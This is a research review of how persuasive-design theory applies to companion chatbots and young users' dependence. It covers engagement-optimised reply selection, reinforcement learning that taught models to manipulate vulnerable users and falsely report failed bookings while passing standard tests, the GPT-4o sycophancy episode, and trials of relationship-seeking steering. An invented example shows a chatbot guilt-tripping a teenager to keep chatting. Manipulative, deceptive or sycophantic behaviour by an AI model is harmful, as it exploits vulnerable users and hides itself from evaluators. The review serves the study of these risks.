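A companion chatbot reduces the effort of finding someone to talk to. It answers within seconds, even at three in the morning, and the user need not worry about waking anyone or being judged. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identifies instant feedback and agreeable replies as among the design elements that contribute to addiction. The chatbot reduces a teenager's autonomy indirectly, by making a call to a friend, though still possible, seem like a lot of trouble by comparison.

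Tailoring corresponds to memory and customised characters in companion chatbots. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. Fogg's principle explains why tailored messages are more persuasive, but it was made for messages like Amazon's discounts, and customers don't become emotionally attached to Amazon. Trials are needed to test whether memory deepens attachment.

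Companion chatbots offer almost no self-monitoring. Replika, Linky and Paradot track the user's "relationship" with a character and award levels for it, which gives her a score to raise but little information about her own habits. A count of the minutes she spends chatting would be real self-monitoring, the one tool on Fogg's list that should increase her autonomy, provided she wants to cut down.

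Conditioning has the most obvious matches. Three of the five apps gave a reward for the first visit of each day, and Linky had slot-machine games. Some apps also have a button that discards a reply and generates another, which is a less obvious match. The quality of the next reply is unpredictable, and the user can keep pressing. This resembles the irregular rewards that Fogg discusses, but the variation comes from how language models produce text, so by his definition it is persuasion only if the makers offer the button to keep people pressing it. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa reject conditioning altogether, partly because it is often not done openly. They also think people act more or less rationally on their beliefs and values, which seems optimistic about users who keep pressing such a button.

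The social cues cover more of what a companion says than the seven tools do. One is similarity to the user. An autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that said it was autistic too and that its family disliked it for that, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports figures consistent with the prediction about engagement. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, and after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience it was over 50% longer. The analysis controlled for the message's position in the conversation. It can't show that these messages made conversations longer, because people who are already absorbed are more likely to write and receive them.

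*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, concludes that telling children a chatbot is artificial may not be enough, which fits Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment.

Features throughout the table may matter mainly in combination. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers, and traced the feeling of a mutual relationship to three things: replies that respond to what the user just wrote, continuity over time, and the appearance of someone with an inner life. In Fogg's scheme these fall under language, tailoring and psychological cues, in different chapters. If they do work mainly in combination, researchers who remove one feature at a time could find little effect from each and wrongly conclude that none of them matters. They would need at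 least four versions of a chatbot, with memory and warmth each switched on or off.

### One evening, coded line by line

The following evening is invented. Nora is 14, and Wren is a chatbot character she set up as a friend her own age. The lines imitate patterns that Chen and Hiniker recorded among young adults, but leave out the romance.

| Moment | What appears on Nora's screen | Principles it fits |
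|---|---|---|
| 1. 7.40 pm, app closed | "How was the maths test? I've been wondering all day." | Several: suggestion, tailoring, social cue |
| 2. She opens the app | "Day 12! Collect your 20 gems." | One: conditioning |
| 3. She reports a bad mark | "That's rotten. You worked so hard on Sunday." | Several: tailoring, praise |
| 4. In the same reply | "Which question threw you?" | One: tunnelling, loosely |
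| 5. She says she feels stupid | "I failed maths twice, you know." | One: social cue (similarity) |
| 6. She mentions that Ella ignored her at lunch | "Ella was never much of a friend." | None |
| 7. She wonders about texting Ella anyway | "Do it now, while you're feeling brave." | One: suggestion |
| 8. She says it is ten and she should sleep | "Already? It gets lonely here." | Several: suggestion (by its timing), social cue |
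| 9. She stays | "Quick, then. Someone has lit the lamp in our lighthouse." | Several: tunnelling, tailoring |
| 10. She says good night | "Sleep well. I'm always here for you." | None |

Four lines fit one principle, four fit several and two fit none. Social facilitation appears nowhere, as one would expect of a private chat.

Lines 7 and 8 are both suggestions, but they have opposite effects on Nora's autonomy. Line 7 helps her do what she was already inclined to do and sends her to another person, while line 8 works against a decision she has just announced. We would therefore learn little about whether a transcript is worrying by counting the persuasive principles in it.

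Line 8 would probably work because Nora doesn't want to abandon someone lonely, which its two codes don't capture. Chen and Hiniker call this soliciting care. When one of their participants wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. The closest idea in Fogg's book is reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa dropped reciprocity from their model because they considered it a characteristic of the user, not the system.

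The taxonomy has no category for line 6 because the line only makes a rival to the chatbot look worse, without requiring anything of Nora. Reduction covers the round-the-clock service in line 10 but not the promise of it. The checklist in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which was written for language models, works better here. An evaluator using it looks for "engagement hooks", which include guilt about absence, cliffhangers and always-available phrasing, and would probably flag lines 8, 9 and 10.

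Another coder might disagree with parts of this coding, for example by counting sympathy in line 3 as a separate social cue. When pairs of Rauh's colleagues independently annotated the apps, they disagreed on about 6% of items overall, and on 12% in an open category for patterns that earlier lists did not cover. Coders of free conversation would probably disagree more often, and any real study of transcripts should report the disagreement rate.

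### A list made for companions

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* starts from the relationship instead of the interface. It draws on real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and includes the traits that the research group found plausibly harmful. It analyses four in detail: the lack of any natural ending, vulnerability to the product being shut down, high attachment anxiety (neediness and jealousy), and a tendency to make users protective. It treats fourteen more briefly, including sycophancy and unconditional friendliness. It links the four to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and to harms, such as reduced autonomy. It describes these links as speculative, so its list has no more experimental support than the table above.

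The list covers much of what the taxonomy leaves out of Nora's evening. The chatbot's criticism of Ella and its complaints of loneliness both belong under attachment anxiety, and the complaints might also make Nora protective. The list also covers the end of a product, which Fogg's principles cannot, because a company that closes a service is not persuading anyone to use it. This matters because dependence includes distress at separation. The paper cites users who mourned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, and owners of Sony's robot dogs who held mourning ceremonies after the company stopped repairing them.

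Another useful distinction in the paper is between giving people what they want now and respecting what they want for themselves. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to quit. Fogg's tools can serve either wish. A companion that keeps Nora up because she asked for five more minutes serves only her immediate wish.

The paper has no trait that covers streaks, notifications, the set-up survey or the affection level. These appear, if at all, as products of commercial incentives. Fogg's list is better at naming features that a designer could quickly remove or an inspector could find on a screen. Some of the paper's traits, such as the possibility of copying a companion, have no obvious connection with dependence.

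The lists made for chatbots also differ on what a good companion would say. One supportive reply that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends tells the user to enjoy her time with friends and adds, "I'll be here when you get back." *EUDAIMONIA* would probably mark that addition as a hook. Only a measure of dependence could settle whether such a promise helps a young person feel free to go out or keeps her attached to the chatbot.

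The paper and the taxonomy also conflict over the effect of other people. The paper treats handling groups poorly as a harmful trait in a companion, because it rewards using the companion alone, and recommends designs that several people can use together. Social facilitation predicts that teenagers would use the companion more if they could see that others were present. Both could be right, in which case adding friends to the app might raise engagement while lowering dependence.

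## Where the assumption of a fixed interface fails

Nora's evening was easy to code because her conversation was already written out. A designer who uses Fogg's list instead starts with a principle and builds a feature that applies it, which users then encounter. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa made this process explicit by turning each principle into a software requirement. The requirement for praise is that the system should praise users through words, images, symbols or sounds, and their example is an exercise app that texts teenagers who reach a goal. An engineer can build such a message, an inspector can find it, and a researcher can switch it off.

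A companion chatbot also praises its users, but nobody wrote the praise or decided when it should come. The framework relies on six assumptions, which neither Fogg nor his successors set out as a list:

- Designers choose the persuasive features in advance, and an inspector can find them.
- All users meet the same feature, or one of a few variants.
- The intention to persuade lies with a designer, or with someone else who passes on or adopts the product.
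- The product has a defined target behaviour.
- Someone can remove one feature without changing the rest.
- The product stays the same until its makers redesign it.

All six hold fairly well for Fogg's glowing pill bottle. Whether they hold for a companion chatbot depends largely on how the company trains the model and selects its replies.

### How Chai rewarded longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explained in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company made these chatbots more engaging, which they considered the critical property of a social chatbot. They started with GPT-J, a language model already small by the standards of the time, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary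 conversations had made its replies bland. Four more steps followed.

1. Collect labels from ordinary use. The company had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Its records showed whether the user had kept talking, had pressed the button that generates a different reply, or had given the reply a star rating. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.
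2. Train a reward model. This is a second, smaller program that reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates the probability that the reply would earn the "engaging" label.
3. Choose among candidates. The chatbot writes four replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.
4. Test on real users. The company randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with the reward model and others to the same chatbot without it, then compared how much they used it.

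A chatbot can start to flatter people, ask follow-up questions or sound lonely more often without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that 5% of its drafts hint at loneliness and that the reward model always scores those drafts highest. If the system sends the highest-scoring of four drafts, users would see such a hint in about 19% of replies (1 − 0.95⁴), almost four times as often as without selection, although the chatbot itself had not changed. With sixteen drafts, they would see it in 56%. These percentages are invented, but Irvine and colleagues found that choosing among sixteen candidates made conversations about 14% longer than choosing among four. They stayed with four because extra candidates required more computing power and slowed the replies.

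Conversation length here means the average number of messages a user sent per session. The reward model using the simple "did the user answer?" label raised it by 51% in its best test. The abstract reports an increase of up to 70%, but the highest figure in the results is 54%, which includes the effect of switching to a better underlying chatbot. The published text also has an "X%" where a result should be, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The overall effect is much less doubtful because it appeared in repeated tests with thousands of users in each group.

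In a longer test, Irvine and colleagues followed new users for thirty days. They compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
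| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13. Surprisingly, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Replies that make it awkward to leave might extend a conversation without giving users a reason to return, though the experiment can't confirm this explanation. Session length and return visits are different kinds of engagement, and a company can train for either.

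The results include no measure of dependence. They also don't describe what the winning replies had in common, so the reward model might have favoured better stories, more flattery or more pleading. An inspector who knew that the company selected replies for engagement might still not have known which persuasive techniques users were meeting. Chai's staff chose the measure of success, but the selection procedure picked the replies. The assumption that designers choose the features in advance therefore fails for generated replies.

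### Manipulation that only a few users meet

Chai's reward model selected among the chatbot's drafts without changing the chatbot. Companies can also use such scores to adjust the model itself to make high-scoring replies more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the score is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They cite Chai's paper as one sign that companies already retrain chatbots on real users' behaviour.

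The researchers took a small chat model that already had safety training and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They trained the chat model towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, repeating the process over several rounds in four settings. In one, a user told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The other two involved advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and questions about politics.

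At first the researchers assumed that every user would reward the wrong behaviour, for instance by giving a thumbs-up when the therapist supported the drug use. Within a few rounds the therapist was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, and the booking assistant was telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Nobody had specified these tactics, and the model's earlier safety training discouraged them. Other models did the same, including one more than three times as large.

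Most people seeking help don't want a therapist to encourage their worst impulses, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied independence. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. The same thing happened when the two groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

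When a chatbot behaves persuasively only in conversations with certain people, the assumption that all users meet the same feature fails. If an app with fixed features shows one group a red button and another a blue one, an inspector can look at both. But an inspector who opened a chatbot account as a confident adult would find a sensible therapist, while a lonely 14-year-old could get something else from the same model. The assumption fails even without such targeting. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and identified ten roles that the companions played, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach. Each role had its own way of interacting, so two people with the same app may meet very different behaviour.

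Bad behaviour also becomes harder to detect. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for toxicity and for excessive agreement with the user, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. When only 2% of users had rewarded bad behaviour, the scores did not differ at all. A test that asks general questions will rarely include the cues that trigger the model's behaviour towards a few vulnerable people.

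Some newer evaluations look at whole conversations instead. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses simulated users with different personalities and concludes that single-prompt tests may miss problems that develop over several turns. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a multi-turn benchmark of how far language models reinforce parasocial behaviour, meaning behaviour based on a one-sided bond like a fan's with a celebrity. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audits how companions respond in vulnerable conversations. Inspection is still possible, but the inspector has to vary the user, repeat the conversation and count how often a behaviour occurs, and can't rule out a behaviour that appears only with a kind of user nobody simulated.

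The experiments also suggest that removing one feature can change others. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The researchers also mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

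If a regulator bans guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye, and the company complies but keeps training the chatbot to prolong conversations, the chatbot might start hinting at a secret instead. The assumption fails whenever training continues with the same reward, because the reward favours whatever replaces the forbidden tactic. It may still hold if the company blocks the replies and does no further training. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* proposes training companions with a penalty for replies that an automatic classifier predicts to be harmful. This also calls for care, because such reinforcement learning could favour harms that the classifier misses.

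Williams and colleagues show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any companion app on sale behaves this way. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the reward was a rating, not a return visit. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They argue that the simulation need not represent most people, because it is enough for a small minority to give such feedback. That seems right, since some unhappy teenagers would probably give a thumbs-up to whatever comforts them at the time.

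### Whose intention, and which target

Fogg's rule that the intent to persuade must come from people fits Chai better than one might expect. Its staff openly intended to lengthen conversations and raise retention, though they didn't intend any particular way of doing so.

The intention might instead lie in the model. Williams and colleagues had some of their trained models write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often planned to manipulate or deceive them. But the researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent. Designers can still be held responsible while that question is open. Berdichevsky and colleagues made them answerable for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, and after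 these experiments a company can reasonably predict that rewarding a chatbot for user approval may make it manipulative.

The user often supplies part of the intention too. A teenager who asks for a jealous boyfriend character somewhat resembles Fogg's buyer of a calorie counter, because she chose the influence herself. But she wanted the jealousy as part of a story, and probably didn't want the character to make her feel guilty about going to bed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that contained harmful behaviour such as harassment and verbal abuse. The chatbot sometimes introduced the harmful content and sometimes went along with what the user had started.

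Fogg admitted that inferring intentions is "tricky business". Atkinson (2006), in a critical review of his book, proposed the word "compusuasion" for the unintended changes in attitude or behaviour that persuasive design causes. The word usefully names what Fogg's definition leaves out, but it does not help predict which unintended changes will occur. The assumption about intention is therefore weaker for chatbots but not false, because a company still intends people to keep using the product, and it is still worth asking what that company measures and rewards.

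Stanford's *The Fogg Behavior Grid* describes a design method that classifies the target behaviour as one of 15 types before considering how to prompt it. "Open the app every day" would be a suitable target, but companions also change behaviour that no designer would have thought of including. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that one participant gave up their religion and another's relationship with their spouse improved, and attributes both changes to what the AI companion had written. Dependence can also arise from what a companion writes, without being a behaviour the designer targeted.

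### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce replies that win approval, especially ones that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls "overly flattering or agreeable". Fogg's nearest categories are praise and similarity to the user. But a designer can attach praise to an event, such as reaching a goal, whereas sycophancy can affect everything a chatbot writes, including which objections it leaves out. If a girl told a chatbot that she was dropping a friend over one bad lunch, a sycophantic reply could agree with her without praising her.

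Sycophancy is also different from relational style. A character can be warm and still tell Nora that she is being unfair to Ella, or agree with everything she types while being cold. To find out which of the two leads to dependence, researchers would have to vary them separately.

Training on people's ratings is a likely cause of sycophancy in language models, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies that found sycophancy and some evidence that such training contributed to it. They add that it remained unclear how much came from this training and how much from the text the models had learned from.

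In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made this problem much worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

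This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that separates the causes. If it is correct, the sycophancy came from the balance between several rewards, not from a flattery feature that someone had added and could take out. OpenAI also noticed that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they generally did. In Fogg's terms, tailoring may have changed the effect of praise, which also makes it harder to study one principle at a time.

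OpenAI's automatic tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard here because sycophancy is a way of getting approval.

In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people later regret. It may do less about dependence, because someone who can't do without a chatbot might also report being satisfied with it. That person would certainly keep coming back, and so would have counted as a success in Chai's day-30 figures.

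The episode also shows how quickly a product can change while its interface stays the same. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's hidden instructions late that Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

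Websites also changed without warning in Fogg's day, but researchers could compare two screenshots, whereas with a chatbot they have to compare samples of conversations. Each user's companion also changes even when the company does nothing, because the app's notes about that user keep growing. I would still call this assumption only weakened, since researchers can preserve much of it by recording the model version, the instructions and the contents of memory. If they record none of these during a month-long trial, they might test two different chatbots without knowing it.

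Slower changes are harder to explain. *Large Language Lovers* raises the suspicion that training for user satisfaction gradually makes companions take more initiative without anyone asking for it. Researchers have measured a rise in relationship-seeking behaviour across 100 models, but this alone can't show whether training for satisfaction caused the rise.

### Changing what the chatbot is given

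Researchers can't decide exactly what a chatbot will write, but they can decide what information it receives. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) bases a theory, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, on this idea. In earlier robot studies, a hidden human operator often controlled the machine, so researchers knew precisely what each participant would see. They can't know this with a language model, so under the theory experimenters change the chatbot's information and measure the persuasive behaviour that results.

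In this three-stage theory, the chatbot's information affects its persuasive behaviour, and this behaviour affects the user's response. Vonschallen and colleagues call the information "knowledge" and divide it into three kinds.

- Self-knowledge covers the chatbot's role, personality and abilities. For Nora's companion Wren, this would include the instruction to be a friend of her own age.
- User-knowledge covers the person it is talking to, such as the note that Nora had a maths test.
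- Context-knowledge covers the situation and the subject, such as the time of day or facts about sleep.

Some of this information comes from training, and the rest from instructions, stored notes and the conversation. The surrounding context includes the user's characteristics and the chatbot's appearance, which researchers should control or at least record. The theory takes its list of possible persuasive behaviours partly from Fogg, so it keeps his categories but changes where they belong in an experiment.

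Researchers could study companion chatbots by giving half of a group a chatbot with notes about their friends and the other half the same chatbot without those notes. They could then count how often each version criticised a friend and, some weeks later, ask the participants how they would feel without the chatbot.

In the first test of the theory, 113 people chatted online with a GPT-4-based agent and made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers measured how far participants shifted resources towards the agent's recommendation. Giving the agent information about the user and about the subject both made it more persuasive. Its arguments were more personal when it had user information, and it sometimes made things up when it lacked information about the subject. Instructing it to be assertive and outgoing had no significant effect.

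A companion's personality may still matter despite this result. Vonschallen and colleagues note that the study had limited statistical power and that their change to the personality was weaker than the other two changes. The effect of an adviser's manner in a single session is also weak evidence of how a character affects a teenager who has known it for months.

More fundamentally, the test left out the middle stage, the chatbot's behaviour, except for an exploratory reading of the conversations, because researchers still lack reliable ways to measure it. Yet this is the stage that replaces Fogg's fixed features. The researchers also varied only the agent's instructions, not its training. The theory has no obvious place for Chai's reward model, which chose among replies that the chatbot had already written. For now, the theory is better as a plan for experiments than as an explanation of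 why one companion is harder to leave than another.

### What still works

Fogg's framework covers more than buttons and menus. The social behaviours he listed in 1998, such as greetings and apologies, can occur in a generated reply as easily as in a recorded one. His categories remain useful for sorting what a chatbot has written. But researchers studying generated replies most need to know which kinds of behaviour will appear, how often, and with which users, and they can't use the categories to predict this.

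A second reply is that much of any companion app is still fixed. Notifications, streaks, paywalls and set-up screens mostly satisfy all six assumptions, although a language model may now write the text of a notification. Chai's paper contains a test of reduction, one of Fogg's tools. Irvine and colleagues deliberately delayed the chatbot's replies, and conversations became 3% shorter with one extra second and 6% shorter with two. Reduction predicts this result, because waiting adds effort. The effect on engagement was much smaller than the reward model's, and the test did not measure dependence, but it shows that researchers can still change a fixed feature and measure the effect.

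Fixed features can also influence the generated replies. At Chai, the button for regenerating a reply produced the labels for the reward model that raised day-30 retention by 24.7%. An inspector could easily find the button and see it as a small convenience or, at worst, a form of conditioning, but would need to see the company's training methods to learn that it also supplied training data. Some laws partly avoid this difficulty by defining a feature by its effect on the user, regardless of who or what designed it.

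A third reply is to put the principles into the chatbot's instructions. Iyengar, Guadagno and colleagues, including Oinas-Kukkonen, suggest in *Future Directions for Behavior Change Support Systems* (2026) using persuasive design principles to guide prompt engineering, which means writing and refining the instructions that a model receives. They make the suggestion in a single sentence, with no example or test. A company could apply it by instructing Wren to suggest only things that Nora has said she wants to do, and never to answer "good night" with a question.

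An instruction like this would restore some of the conditions the framework depends on, because someone would have chosen it in advance, an inspector could read it, and a researcher could delete it. But the training and the conversation so far also influence the reply. By OpenAI's own account, changing the hidden instructions on a Sunday night in April 2025 reduced much of the harm, but it still decided to withdraw the model the next day.

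Designers would also have to know which principles to include in the model's instructions. Iyengar and colleagues cite the review of web-based health programmes by Kelders and colleagues as support for personalisation, self-monitoring and social support. But in that review, the group of principles that includes personalisation and self-monitoring had no detectable association with adherence. Adherence to a health programme is also a poor guide to what a companion chatbot should do at bedtime. A more useful test would run thousands of conversations between the same model and varied simulated users, with and without the instruction about saying good night, and count how often the model responds to a goodbye by giving the user a reason to stay.

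## Month-long randomised trials with adults

Tests with simulated users can measure how often a chatbot makes it awkward to end a conversation, but not whether people miss it afterwards. Four teams have run randomised trials with adults, lasting between two weeks and a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest project, two trials with 3,534 British adults in total, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It is also the closest to the comparison that Fogg's list requires, because the researchers changed only how strongly one model encouraged a relationship with the user.

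### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking" for two groups of chatbot behaviour. The first is human-like cues (a personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience). The second is behaviour that builds a relationship, such as a chatbot gradually disclosing more about itself and showing interest in the user. Fogg would have classed most of these as psychological or language cues. The term is broader than "relational style", which means a warm, first-person way of talking that promises continued support, because a chatbot can joke or claim to have had a childhood without promising support.

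The obvious way to make a model warmer is to instruct it to be warm. But such instructions are hard to set at a precise strength, and a participant who types "stop being so chummy" may undo them. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. If *h* is the model's list and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives

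*h* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it receives one full copy of the vector, and at −1 the same copy with its sign reversed. No instruction appears anywhere, so the user has nothing to argue with.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write roughly 5,500 test cases, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. An automatic procedure then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The researchers chose a version that works at layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

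The trials set the vector's strength, λ, at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. In an invented example, a user who complains about her manager might get a numbered list of options at −1, while at +1 the model might reply that it had been worrying about her all day. In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed nearly as coherent. One unit of λ moved the rated behaviour by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. An equivalent step in written instructions to two other models moved it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

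This partly gets around the difficulty with generated replies, because the researchers could set how much of one kind of behaviour each participant encountered. But the setting changes every part of that behaviour at once. If people become attached at +0.5, this experiment can't show whether the jokes or the claims of feeling caused it.

### Twenty versions and two schedules

In the main trial, 2,028 people, a sample matched to the UK census, talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, a topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates), and whether the model could draw on that person's earlier conversations. Crossing these factors gave 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, with roughly a hundred people in each. Everyone's answers counted towards every comparison, so the researchers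 could test the effect of memory by comparing about a thousand people whose model had it with about a thousand whose model did not.

In the other trial, a separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. An effect that appears after a month of conversations but not after one must depend on repetition. Each trial randomly assigned people to a version of the model, but people were not randomly assigned to a trial, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them. Nearly nine in ten participants completed each trial.

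Participants in the main trial were paid to keep to a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show whether a warmer chatbot makes people talk for longer or come back more often. Kirk and colleagues use "engaging" to mean that participants rated a model as engaging, not that they used it more. The fixed schedule is partly an advantage for studying dependence. The groups had roughly the same amount of contact with the model, so any difference in how much they missed it is unlikely to come from heavier use.

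### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction separate "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally rise and fall together, but they can diverge, as when someone opens the same phone game every evening although it has bored her for weeks. Kirk and colleagues wanted to see whether a relationship-seeking model could cause this.

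The researchers measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the model had been. Their main measure of wanting, which they call separation distress, was a weekly rating of the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This comes close to measuring the distress at separation that is one half of emotional dependence. It is a slightly less exact measure of wanting, because sadness at an ending is not quite the same as a drive to continue.

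The differences in the table are between the two positive strengths and the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | The gap shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) | Little change in the gap |
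| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |
| Seeing the model as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Steady from the first week |

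Liking changed much as a novelty effect would predict. Participants found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging with each session (−0.17 points) and the relationship-avoiding ones slightly more engaging (+0.19 points). Over twenty sessions, this removed 62% of the relationship-seeking models' initial advantage. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot by asking people which reply they prefer is therefore testing them when warmth is most appealing.

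Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and relationship-seeking made the rise steeper. Kirk and colleagues describe this as growing attachment, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. It looks more like a reaction to the approaching end than a steadily strengthening bond. Still, all the groups faced the same end, and the people with relationship-seeking models were more distressed by it. There is strong evidence that their distress was higher on average, but only weak evidence that it also grew faster (p = 0.045).

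Participants felt less connected and less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues argue that this is evidence against a harmless explanation, in which the relationships were maturing as good friendships do. Early excitement also wears off in a good friendship, and people may miss a friend more the longer they have known them, but they should also feel more connected and better understood.

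Attachment and liking both peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers suggest that people become sceptical of a machine that gushes or claims a human past. For anyone auditing these products, this means that the most blatant character in an app may not be the one that users find hardest to leave. It also means that the plus-against-minus differences in the table understate the effect of moderate warmth. However, those differences are measured against models that the researchers had made deliberately cold, so some of the gap may come from coldness putting people off.

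### Saying goodbye

Participants might report sadness because a survey had asked about it, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told people that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to the model once. Those who said goodbye had reported far more separation distress than those who did not (an average of 66 against 36), which is some evidence that the survey question measured something real.

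The goodbyes gave less clear evidence about the effect of relationship-seeking. They were most common at +0.5, as the distress ratings would predict, but they were also fairly common with the coldest model. As a result, the average for relationship-seeking versions did not differ detectably from the average for relationship-avoiding ones (p = 0.389). Kirk and colleagues think people were curious how such a formal system would respond to a farewell. This may be right, since 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths. But the explanation is post hoc, and some people probably say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness.

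### How many people showed the worrying pattern

Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking the model and one for separation distress. Both lines rose for 45% of participants and fell for 19%. For another 13%, liking rose but separation distress did not. For the remaining 23%, separation distress rose while liking fell, which they call signals of dependency formation.

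People were sorted only by the direction of each line, so the 23% includes someone whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by one point. The rise in sadness in the last week will also have put many people in this group. The 23% is therefore not the share of people who became dependent.

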